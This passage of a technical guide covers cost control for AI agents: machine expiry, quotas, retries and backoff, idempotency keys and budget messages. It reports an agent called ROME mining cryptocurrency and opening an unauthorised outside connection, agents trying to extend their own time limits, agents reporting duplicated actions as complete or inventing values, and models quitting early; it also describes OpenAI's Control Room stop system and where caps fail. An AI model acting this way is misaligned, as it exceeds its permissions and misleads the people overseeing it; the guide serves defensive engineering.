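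A rented machine belongs to the cloud account, not to the run that started it, so it stays on after the agent stops, until someone shuts it down. A cap on the agent can therefore leave machines running, for example if it stops the agent at step 50 when the agent would have shut them down at step 51.

The solution is to give each machine an expiry time when it starts. Google Cloud's *Limit the run time of a VM* explains how to set one. When the time runs out, Google stops the machine by default, or deletes it if the customer prefers. Deletion is usually better for an agent's temporary machines, since a stopped machine's disk still costs money, but the agent has to save its results elsewhere first. Google Cloud's *Limit the run time of VMs in a MIG* shows how to write the expiry time into a template for a group of machines. If the agent can start machines only from such a template, it can't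 leave the expiry time out.

With a four-hour expiry and no renewal, a batch of four machines costs at most $480. Customers can also allow extra time for programs to finish cleanly. Google Cloud's *About graceful shutdown* suggests 15 minutes for work that should take ten. If the hourly price stays the same during those 15 minutes, the maximum rises to $510.

But the expiry applies to each batch separately. Once the four machines shut down, the agent has its full quota again and can start four more. If it does so every four hours for a week, it starts 42 batches and spends $20,160, the same as before. Preventing this requires a cumulative limit on machine-hours. A limit of 32 machine-hours a week would allow two full batches, costing $960.

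A short expiry is inconvenient for jobs that take days. One option is to let a program outside the agent extend the expiry by an hour at a time, as long as the run is active and has budget left. If that program crashes, the machines shut down within an hour, at a cost of no more than $120. The agent shouldn't be able to renew its own machines, because an agent stuck in a loop might keep renewing them, and agents have tried to extend their own time limits before.

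### The ROME incident

Quotas on new machines don't stop an agent from misusing the ones its owner already has. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of an agent model called ROME. The agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had already set up, and it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of the task instructions or necessary for the tasks.

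Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Nothing in the training results had alerted the team. The team first treated the violations as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the alerts with its training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions itself.

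The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scores well. They don't explain how mining would have raised the agent's score. They also don't say how much computing the mining used, so the cost could have been trivial or serious.

Most of the caps discussed so far would not have helped:

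- A spending cap might never have triggered, because a GPU costs the same per hour whether it is training a model or mining.
- A quota on the number of GPUs would have had no effect, because the agent used ones the team had already provided.
- A time limit on each episode would have cut the mining short if it also killed leftover processes, but the agent could have started again in the next episode.

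If the agent's tasks didn't need a GPU, a quota of zero GPUs for its sandbox (the isolated environment where its code ran) would have been more useful. That wouldn't have protected GPUs the agent reached some other way. Blocking all outgoing connections except to approved addresses would probably have made the mining pointless, since a miner has to communicate with the outside world to earn anything.

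An alert for unusual activity might also have caught mining on ordinary processors. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues studied used less than 14% of one processor core on average, so an agent that kept several cores busy for an hour would stand out. Mining is harder to spot on GPUs in a training cluster because they are supposed to be busy.

### Halting jobs from one place

Large developers run so many jobs that stopping one can be slow if someone first has to work out which machines it is using. In *Control Room* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that tracks model workloads across its research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Olivier (2026) notes in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert at OpenAI had not led to the expected stop.

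A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

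The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of these permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove it. A thousand agents that each take a step every five seconds could take another 7,000 steps in that time.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it get no output until it is working again. That could interrupt a lot of research at once, but it also means an agent can't escape Control Room by disabling it. 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models and that the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

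The 35 seconds start only when a person or system decides to stop the job, and noticing the problem can take much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that window. A job that costs $10,000 an hour uses $5,000 in half an hour and $97 in 35 seconds, so faster detection would save far more than a faster stop.

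Cutting off a model's output also doesn't stop what the agent has already started. A script could keep running, and a rented machine would keep costing money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company reduces this risk by isolating its models during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training takes place without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

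Most companies can't isolate their agents this way, because the agents need the internet to do their work. To stop one completely, a company would have to block its key at the gateway, kill its control group, revoke its cloud credentials and shut down any machines it had rented. Doing this by hand could easily take longer than 35 seconds, so it's worth writing and testing a script in advance.

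## Handling rate limits, retries and backoff

When an agent exceeds a service's rate limit, the service usually refuses the request, and the agent or the software running it has to retry or give up. Giving up can make a whole task fail when waiting a few seconds would have been enough. Retrying too soon or too often sends more traffic to a service that is already refusing it, and repeating a payment request that has already gone through can charge a customer twice.

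### What the service sends back

Web services answer each request with a three-digit status code. The HTTP Working Group defines code 429, "Too Many Requests", for a caller that has sent too many in a given time. The response may include a Retry-After header, a line that specifies how long the caller should wait. According to http.dev's *Retry-After*, the same header can come with code 503, which means the service is overloaded or down for maintenance.

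Retry-After is optional, and a service sends it only after refusing a request. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes headers that give a service's quota policy and current limits, so that callers can slow down before they are refused. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a 429 error can mean either a brief rate limit or a used-up daily or weekly plan. The program running the agent has to read the rest of the response to know which it is. Google also returned a 429 when it blocked a Gemini customer for about 15 hours over a spending cap. A program that retried every minute would have sent about 900 useless requests in that time. Other refusals have their own codes, such as 402 for spent credit and 403 for a missing permission, and waiting doesn't fix either of them.

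In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the program switches to the user's next account when a plan runs out. This keeps the work going but defeats a spending cap unless both accounts count toward the same total.

Callers can ignore the Retry-After header. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search agents by refusing their requests with 429 and 503 responses, each with a ten-second Retry-After. OpenAI's agent retried the 503 before the ten seconds were up and never retried the 429, while Anthropic's agent retried neither.

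### Backoff and jitter

Exponential backoff means waiting longer after each failure, and jitter means making the wait random. The usual combination is "full jitter". Before retry n, the caller waits for

a random time between 0 and min(M, b × 2ⁿ)

where b is a base time and M is a maximum. With a base of 1 second and a maximum of 60, the first retry comes within 2 seconds, the second within 4 and the third within 8. From the sixth onward, each comes within 60 seconds.

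Without random jitter, callers that fail together also retry together. Suppose a service accepts ten requests a second, and 100 agents fail at the same instant and start backing off. Without jitter, all 100 retry after 2 seconds and ten get through. The other 90 retry 4 seconds later and ten more get through. The last ten succeed on their tenth retry, about six minutes after the start. With full jitter, most of the 100 get through within about 15 seconds.

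The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker tested this in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* by simulating many clients competing for one resource. tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) summarises the results. Backoff alone barely reduced contention, because retries still came in clusters, only further apart. Brooker had to leave backoff alone off the comparison charts because it did so badly. Full jitter did best on server load and completion time combined.

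Agents that call language models are especially likely to fail together, because when an account's token allowance for the minute runs out, the provider refuses requests from every agent on that account. Jobs scheduled for the same time send their requests together even when nothing has failed, so it helps to add a short random delay to their start times too.

Full jitter doesn't guarantee any minimum wait, as Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* notes, so a caller might retry almost immediately. If the service sends a Retry-After header, the caller should wait that long plus a random extra delay.

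### Retries that multiply

Retries in different layers of software multiply. If an agent's program, the gateway it calls and the gateway's client library each make up to four attempts, one model call can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. If the model receives the final error and tries twice more, the total can reach 192. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, which can multiply the load on a struggling database by 243.

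Such a stack is easy to build by accident because many agent frameworks and client libraries retry by default. *PAST-Bench* (2026) lists the retry rules of several agents. One of them, Hermes, makes up to three attempts at a model call and has a streaming layer that retries up to twice. If the streaming retries happen within each attempt, one call can become nine requests.

AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises retrying in only one layer. For model calls, the gateway seems the best choice because it handles the traffic of every agent that shares the limit. Retries in the other layers should then be switched off.

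Even one layer can quadruple the traffic during an outage if it retries every request three times. A **retry budget** limits the total number of retries across all requests. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes one in Amazon's client libraries that works as a token bucket, where each retry uses tokens and successful requests restore them. If 1,000 requests fail during an outage and each is retried three times, the service receives 4,000 requests. With a budget of 100 retries and no successes to refill it, the service receives 1,100.

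A **circuit breaker** stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS prefers retry budgets because circuit breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery. Circuit breakers can also make a partial outage worse by blocking requests that would have succeeded. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) discusses a milder version that blocks only retries and lets first attempts through.

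With a full circuit breaker, an agent can find out that a tool is down and work on something else, instead of using up a step on each failed call. AWS's advice was written for ordinary software and doesn't cover this advantage.

### Retries that duplicate an action

A 429 is normally safe to retry because the service refused the request before acting on it. Retrying after a timeout is more dangerous because the request may have failed, may have succeeded with the reply lost, or may still be on its way.

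Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes of work such as billing customers and sending emails. When a reply got lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

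Waiting longer before checking only partly solves this. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

An **idempotency key**, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request, works better. If the service receives the same key twice, it acts once and returns the original result for the repeat. Offering keys on every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that used the original key while the first request was still on its way caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

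A prompt's wording can also confuse some models about which key to use. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an unrelated, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the retry with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right with either wording. There is little reason to leave this to the model, since code can store a key and reattach it without error.

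Keys also expire after 24 hours on the services in *RetryBench*, so if an agent hits a weekly quota, its key could expire before the quota resets and it can retry. *Building Blocks for HTTP APIs (httpapi) Internet Drafts* lists an October 2025 draft standard for sending keys in a common format, but the standard won't help with services that don't support keys.

Li also found that code that automatically retried timeouts and server errors as well as rate limits cut the share of episodes with exactly the right result from 72% to 50%. Code that retried only 429s and 503s caused no increase in duplicates and used about 5% fewer tokens than leaving every decision to the model.

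### When the model decides whether to retry

Each retry the model decides on is another paid step. At step 100 of the earlier cached example, five such retries would cost about 65 cents. Code can repeat a tool call five times with no model charges.

Models are also bad at waiting. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that they usually receive text and no direct measure of elapsed time. A model that reads "wait 30 seconds" may call again immediately, and without a tool that pauses, its only alternative is to stop. Adding timestamps isn't enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that models given the time still didn't account for it as people would when deciding whether to use a tool.

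The wording of an error message can determine whether an agent recovers. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 24 tasks in which one call hit a rate limit. The agents had no clock and could call only the task's own tools. The table shows the average share of tasks in which they recovered.

| What the error told the model | Recovered |
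|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| That it had reached a rate limit | 5% |
| The same, plus "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The same, plus an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

Mentioning the rate limit made the agents much more likely to give up than saying nothing about the cause. In 150 widely used tool servers, Xu and Wu found 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step, but none of them named the call to repeat. The 88% figure is probably too optimistic for real services, because the simulated limit disappeared immediately and an agent that ignored the wait still succeeded.

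Smaller models also tend not to retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did.

Other agents retry with a different call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials, most with one injected fault. After a timeout, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but made three identical calls in only 1.1%. Kraishan gives no figure for trials without a fault, so some of these runs may have been normal work. Rewording a search doesn't help when the limit applies to all searches, and it makes a loop harder to detect.

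An agent could also skip the failed call and invent the result. The closest evidence is about missing information rather than rate limits. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it. In *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), agents that ran into a tool's limitations often solved the problem incorrectly or stopped early. Checking the final answer against the log of successful calls would catch some invented results.

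Agents struggle most when a limit doesn't lift. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), three simple baseline agents recovered from some timeouts but completed none of the tasks with rate limits. Repeating or repairing the call didn't help with those tasks, and the results suggest that an agent needs to change its plan.

The main reason to let code retry brief faults first is that few of them then reach the model. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered agents' scores. At that rate, a run with 50 calls has a 0.5% chance of avoiding every failure. If code retries each failed call once, the chance that the model never sees a failure rises to about 61%, and with two retries to 95%. These figures assume that failures are independent, but rate-limit errors come in clusters, so the retries need waits between them.

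However, automatic retries may do more to save money than to prevent failed tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave a coding agent up to two automatic retries, with delays of one and two seconds. The agent had already recovered from the temporary fault in all 102 runs without them, so they couldn't improve its success rate.

### Sharing one rate limit among many agents

Agents on one account usually share its rate limit. If each agent handles its own retries, whichever calls at the right moment gets through, and an unlucky agent can use up its retries and fail. A scheduler in the gateway avoids this by queuing requests and releasing them only as fast as the provider allows.

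Dividing the limit equally wastes any idle agent's share. A fairer rule, called max-min fairness, starts with equal shares and divides whatever some agents don't need among those that need more. Suppose four agents share 500,000 input tokens a minute and need 50,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 400,000. An equal share is 125,000, so the first two agents get all they need. That leaves 350,000, so the other two get 175,000 each.

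The shares should go to runs, not to individual agents. Otherwise a run that starts 19 subagents gets 20 times the share of a run with a single agent. Requests that a person is waiting for can reasonably go ahead of overnight jobs, as long as those jobs keep a small guaranteed share.

Slowing every agent down equally can make delays worse, because prompt caches expire while agents wait. If an agent at step 100 of the earlier example waits in the queue for six minutes, its cache expires and its next call has to process about 400,000 tokens again. Unlike cache reads, these count toward Anthropic's rate limit, so they use 80% of the 500,000 tokens allowed in that minute. The other agents then wait longer, and their caches may expire too. When the limit is tight, it is better to run a few agents at full speed and delay starting the others.

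### What code should handle and what the model should hear

Some systems already divide error handling this way. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), code retries rate-limit errors with exponential backoff and passes the model only its own errors, such as wrong arguments. The table applies the same division to the other failures. The one-minute threshold comes from *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*.

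| Failure | What code does | What the model hears |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit with a wait of up to a minute | Waits, adds a random delay and retries within the retry budget | Nothing, unless the retries run out |
| Rate limit with a longer wait | Blocks the tool until the limit lifts | When the tool will be available, and which alternatives it may use |
| Spent plan or credit | Stops calls and alerts the owner | The allowance is gone; don't look for another account |
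| Missing permission | Doesn't retry | Which permission is missing, and whom to ask |
| Overloaded service | Retries a few times with backoff | The tool is down, if the retries fail |
| Timeout while reading data | Retries | Nothing, unless the retries run out |
| Timeout on an action with an idempotency key | Retries with the same key | Nothing, unless the retries run out |
| Timeout on an action without a key | Doesn't retry | The action may have happened; ask a person if a check can't settle it |
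| Wrong arguments | Doesn't retry | The full error message |

If the model itself has no allowance left, it can't process any messages, so the program has to save the work and alert the owner without it.

Blocking the tool during a long wait matters because a model without a clock can't follow "try again at 2:30 pm". The program can unblock the tool at 2:30 and tell the model then. If the model has nothing else to do in the meantime, the program can pause the run, which then uses no tokens until it resumes.

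The position of the error message can also matter. Woo and colleagues built a system that repeats the error in a new message, along with advice to retry, correct the call or stop. On one benchmark of tool failures, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, and a program that passed on the exact type of fault did better than the system. A developer who controls the tool should therefore have it return the type of failure in a fixed format, so that the code and the model don't have to infer it from the wording.

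## Telling the agent its budget

Some agents do much better when they know how much of their budget is left, but others don't benefit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a running count of its remaining tool calls. It fixed 55% of a set of software issues, compared with 37% under the same cap without the count. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that agents told their token budgets did no better than agents given an irrelevant sentence. The results probably differ because the coding agent had many ways to save calls, while Nabi's agents had only about two attempts at each task.

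### Tracking, forecasting and choosing

To work within a budget, an agent has to track how much it has used, forecast how much the rest of the task will need, and choose actions that use less when the budget is tight. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

**Tracking** is the easiest to fix, because code can do it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens to turn its own abilities into software that takes little compute to run. Many agents used up their tokens and were stopped. Some did much better when the researchers let them continue, so poor tracking explained part of the failures, but most of the weak results had other causes.

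The program running the agent can subtract what each step uses from the budget and tell the agent what is left. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) keeps one balance for tool calls and another for output tokens. It deducts a tool call only if the call succeeds. An agent that keeps repeating a failing call would therefore never see its tool-call balance fall, so a counter meant to catch loops should include failed calls.

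Code should also do any arithmetic. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares two prompts for an agent with 500 questions to answer and $10,000 to spend on searches. One gives the price of a search and the number made so far, and the other gives the number of searches left. If a search costs $40 and the agent has made 100, it has (10,000 − 4,000) ÷ 40 = 150 left. With the first prompt, the model has to work that out itself at every question.

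**Forecasting** is much harder. Models estimate their budget use poorly before they start, and their estimates don't reliably improve as they go. *BAGEN* replayed unfinished runs to five models, told them how much they had already used, and asked for either a range for how much more they would need or a verdict that the task was impossible. In all four types of task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. In runs that went on to fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

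A model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily forecast its costs better. On software issues, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most (72%), but its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58%, and its ranges contained the true remaining cost 44% of the time. The models already had an accurate total of past spending, so a counter alone won't fix their forecasts.

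An agent needs to know the prices of its tools to choose well, so *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts a price list in the agent's first prompt, next to the budget. In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use such prices to find the cheapest way to plan part of a trip. The agent could carry out each step separately or use combined tools that covered several steps and sometimes cost slightly less than the separate steps. GPT-5 found the cheapest plan in 96% of five-step tasks and 75% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 84% and 35%. A simple rule that always picked the tool with the lowest average cost per step found it in 11% and 3%.

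The models were less wasteful than these scores suggest. Each basic tool cost between 15 and 25 units, so a five-step task cost about 100. If the reported overspending is in the same units, as it appears to be, even the simple rule overspent by only 0.27. Repeated and unnecessary calls added far more to the cost. DeepSeek-V3.1 overspent by an average of 2.2 units, but by only 0.2 once Qian and colleagues left out the tasks with such calls. Models also found the cheapest plan more often when the price differences were larger.

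Price changes during a task caused more trouble. The model had to detect them from the tool costs because nothing announced them, and in the hardest version GPT-5 found the cheapest plan only 35% of the time. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But announcing a price change takes almost no effort, so a program should do it anyway.

### Ways to control how much a model uses

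Early methods tried to limit the length of a single answer. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), known as TALE, put a token budget in the prompt. According to Nabi and colleagues, this kind of instruction shortens a model's reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy, though the model may not follow it.

A program can also control the length of the reasoning directly, which *s1* (2025) called "budget forcing". If the reasoning reaches the limit, the program ends it and makes the model answer. If the model tries to answer too soon, the program adds a word such as "Wait" and lets it continue. Liu and colleagues adapted this second technique for agents. When their agent proposed an answer, the program replied "Wait, you still have remaining tool budget" and told it to look at more sources. The program let the agent finish only after five consecutive rounds without a tool call.

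A third approach is to train the model to economise, usually with reinforcement learning. The simplest reward gives one point for success and subtracts a penalty for each token:

reward = success − λ × tokens used

This can teach a model to give up. Suppose λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens and a task takes 10,000 tokens. Trying costs 0.5 points and quitting immediately costs nothing, so the model scores better by quitting any task that it has less than a 50% chance of solving. Penalising only the tokens above a budget B avoids this for tasks that fit:

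reward = success − λ × max(0, tokens used − B)

If the prompt states the budget B, and B changes from one training run to the next, the model can learn to use the number. But the model then has no reason to use less than B.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) is about training agents for budgets that vary in this way. For tasks in a set of simulated apps, the prompt shows the agent after each step how many tokens that step used and how many are left. Before each step, the agent has to write down how many tokens it will use and stay within that number. Only the agent's own output counts toward the budget, so an agent trained this way could still run up a large bill by reading long files.

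Training can also improve forecasts, but only to a limited extent. In *BAGEN*, a small model learned from examples to tell whether it could still finish a puzzle within its budget, and its accuracy rose from 26% to about 90%. The ranges it predicted for its budget use were still wrong more than half the time, even after further reinforcement learning. When trained by reinforcement learning without the examples, the model either called every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format. Models also kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score on a different type of task.

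### Does a running count help?

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, call their running count the Budget Tracker. Its opening prompt gives advice for different levels of remaining budget. For a web research agent with more than 70% left, for example, the advice is to send three to five varied searches at once. With 10% to 30% left, it is to send one precise search and open at most one page. The program also adds the number of calls used and remaining after every tool result. The comparison agent had the same cap but received neither the advice nor the counts.

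| Task and model | Cap on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Average cost per task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ and 6.8¢ |
| Customer service (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.6¢ and 2.7¢ |
| Customer service (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.9¢ and 3.0¢ |
| Software issues (Gemini 3 Flash) | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.5¢ and 18.9¢ |
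| Software issues (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.6¢ and 23.3¢ |

The largest gain came where the cap constrained the agent most. On software issues with a cap of 50 calls, the agent without the tracker used an average of 46, so many runs must have hit the cap or come close. Allowing 20 more calls raised its success rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests that the lower cap cut off runs that were about to succeed. An agent that knows it has five calls left can stop exploring and submit what it has.

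In web research, the agent without the tracker had the opposite problem. It made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100, because it stopped as soon as it had a plausible answer or got stuck. With the tracker and a cap of 10 searches, it did about as well as it had with a cap of 100 and no tracker, and cost 31% less.

At the same cap, though, agents with the tracker cost slightly more in every row of the table. Telling an agent its budget can get better results for the money, but it reduces spending only if the owner also lowers the cap.

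The tests don't show whether the count or the advice caused the gains, or rule out that any extra text would have helped. To test this last possibility, Nabi and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B short programs with one bug each and a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some agents were told their budget, some saw no extra text, and some saw a "placebo" sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Each row in the table covers 544 runs.

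| Cap | Extra sentence | Programs fixed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enforced | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Not enforced | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Enforced | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 |
| Enforced | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the agent its budget did not seem to help and may have done slight harm. It improved results by 4.4 points compared with no added sentence, but a placebo sentence improved them by 7.2. The difference was −2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. At a tighter cap of about one attempt, the difference was −4.2 points, and the interval just excluded zero. Smaller tests found no benefit from a countdown after each attempt, an instruction to plan, or a warning about the consequences of overspending.

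Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo, and its mention of evaluations might have changed the model's behaviour. Still, the result makes Liu and colleagues' smaller gains hard to interpret, because a two-point improvement in web research could easily be the effect of extra text. The 18.6-point gain on software issues is much larger than the placebo effect, although the tasks and models were different.

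Nabi's agents also had little use for the information, because they could only submit a complete program at each attempt and had no files to skip or tests to postpone. Tokens are also hard for a model to count, but it can easily plan around eight remaining tool calls, so Nabi and colleagues suggest testing a cap on rounds. They say their result may not hold for frontier models or larger software tasks.

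### Budgets in model APIs

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a built-in version of the running count, a beta feature that shows some Claude models a countdown of the tokens left for a whole task. The developer sets the total, which must be at least 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's servers update the countdown as the model works, and only the model sees it.

The budget is a soft limit, and Claude may exceed it to avoid stopping in the middle of an action. The older `max_tokens` setting instead cuts off a response at a fixed length. The model can't see that limit, so the response may end mid-sentence. Anthropic recommends combining the two settings for a hard cap on cost, but `max_tokens` applies to each request separately, so fifty requests limited to 64,000 tokens each could still produce 3.2 million tokens.

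In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a separate feature that puts a hard limit on a whole session for agents that run on its own platform. The developer sets a maximum cost in dollars, and the platform adds up the token costs of every thread in the session and pauses the session at the cap (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*). A developer could give the model a task budget to plan by and use the session budget as the backstop.

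A task budget counts each token once, when the model writes it or first reads it in a tool result. It doesn't track spending, because it leaves out the history that the program resends at every step. That history makes later steps cost more, so in the earlier cached example, doubling the task budget would more than triple the spending.

Developers can also make the countdown inaccurate by accident. After compaction, the program has to tell Anthropic how many tokens remain, or the countdown restarts from the full total. Without that update, if an agent added 4,000 tokens a step and compacted every 25 steps, a 400,000-token budget would never fall much below 300,000. The opposite mistake is to keep sending the full history while also lowering the remaining figure by hand, which makes the countdown fall too fast and the model finish early.

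A budget that is obviously too small can make Claude refuse the task, do a reduced version of it or stop partway. Anthropic's example is 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. A developer who sees unexpected refusals after setting a budget should raise the budget before looking for other causes. Anthropic suggests starting from the 99th percentile of what similar tasks used without a budget. That should prevent most refusals, but the typical run will then finish long before the countdown matters.

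### Stopping early because of a perceived limit

A model can also cut its work short because it underestimates how much space it has left. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that in 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached what it estimated to be the end of its context window (the most text it can process at once), it began summarising its work and making quicker decisions. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low.

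Cognition called this "context anxiety". It turned on a version of the model with a million-token window but used only 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of space, and the shortcuts stopped.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in six models. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, in versions that needed up to 4,095 moves. Every solution fitted within the models' limits. A panel of other models checked each model's reasoning for statements that the task was too long or beyond its capacity. The table shows how many of each model's failures involved giving up for this reason.

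| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition complained about, did this much less than its predecessor. But the study examined what models wrote about long puzzles, not how they behaved as a context window filled up, so it doesn't contradict Cognition's observation. Refusing to write out 4,095 moves isn't always a mistake either, since an agent could write a short program to generate them.

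Responses that mentioned a lack of space were 15 percentage points less likely to be correct, after adjusting for the model and the number of discs. When they were correct, they were 54% longer than other correct responses, so mentioning the lack of space evidently didn't make the models concise. Some attempts may have been going badly, which could have caused both the mentions and the errors.

Igbinedion and colleagues also asked the models afterwards how many tokens they had used. Models that had mentioned a lack of space overestimated by 24% on average, while the others underestimated by 19%. This fits *BAGEN*'s finding that models usually underestimate their usage, and suggests that the minority that overestimate are the ones that give up early.

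Igbinedion and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning a small open model on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. On new five-disc puzzles, the share of responses with complaints fell from 28% to 12%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. But training on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, lowered accuracy to 47%.

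### Skipping checks and using up the allowance

An agent trying to save money may drop its checks first, because the answer already looks finished. Liu and colleagues built a system, BATS, that checks each proposed answer against the question, then decides whether to accept it, continue or start again with a new approach. In a version that stopped at the first accepted answer, removing the checks lowered accuracy in web research from 18.7% to 15.4%. Reserving part of the budget for checking is therefore worthwhile.

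A large budget can have the opposite effect. The full version of BATS kept making new attempts until it ran out of calls, even after it had accepted an answer. It got 24.6% of the questions right, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent under the same cap. But it made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents, so each additional correct answer cost over $8. That could be worth paying for an important question but not for a trivial one, and the agent can't tell from its budget which kind it has.

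In another test, BATS stopped at its first accepted answer and reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question. Running the basic agent repeatedly and taking a majority vote cost over 50 cents for about the same accuracy. Stopping early saved more than half the money, so an agent should be told that it doesn't have to spend its whole budget.

### Writing a budget message

A program could add a message like this after each tool result:

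> You have used 12 of 40 tool calls and $1.10 of $4.00. A search costs about 1 cent and a full test run about 10 cents. Keep 5 calls for checking and saving your work. Stop as soon as the task is done, even if budget remains. If you can't finish within the budget, save what you have and say what is left to do.

The message gives tool calls as well as money because a model can count calls more easily. The $4 target is set a little below the enforced cap. No published test covers this exact wording, and the details should change with the task. It might also help to add a figure from past runs, such as "similar tasks usually take 25 calls", because models forecast badly on their own.

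Budget figures that change during the run should go at the end of the prompt. If they appear near the beginning, every update breaks the prompt cache, which could make the budget message one of the most expensive parts of the run.

In some cases it is better to withhold the figure:

- **The cap is only a backstop.** If a normal run costs $1 and the cap is $10, the agent has nothing to plan around, and the larger number may encourage it to keep going.
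- **The agent has no real choices.** With only one or two attempts at a short task, the budget takes up space without helping.
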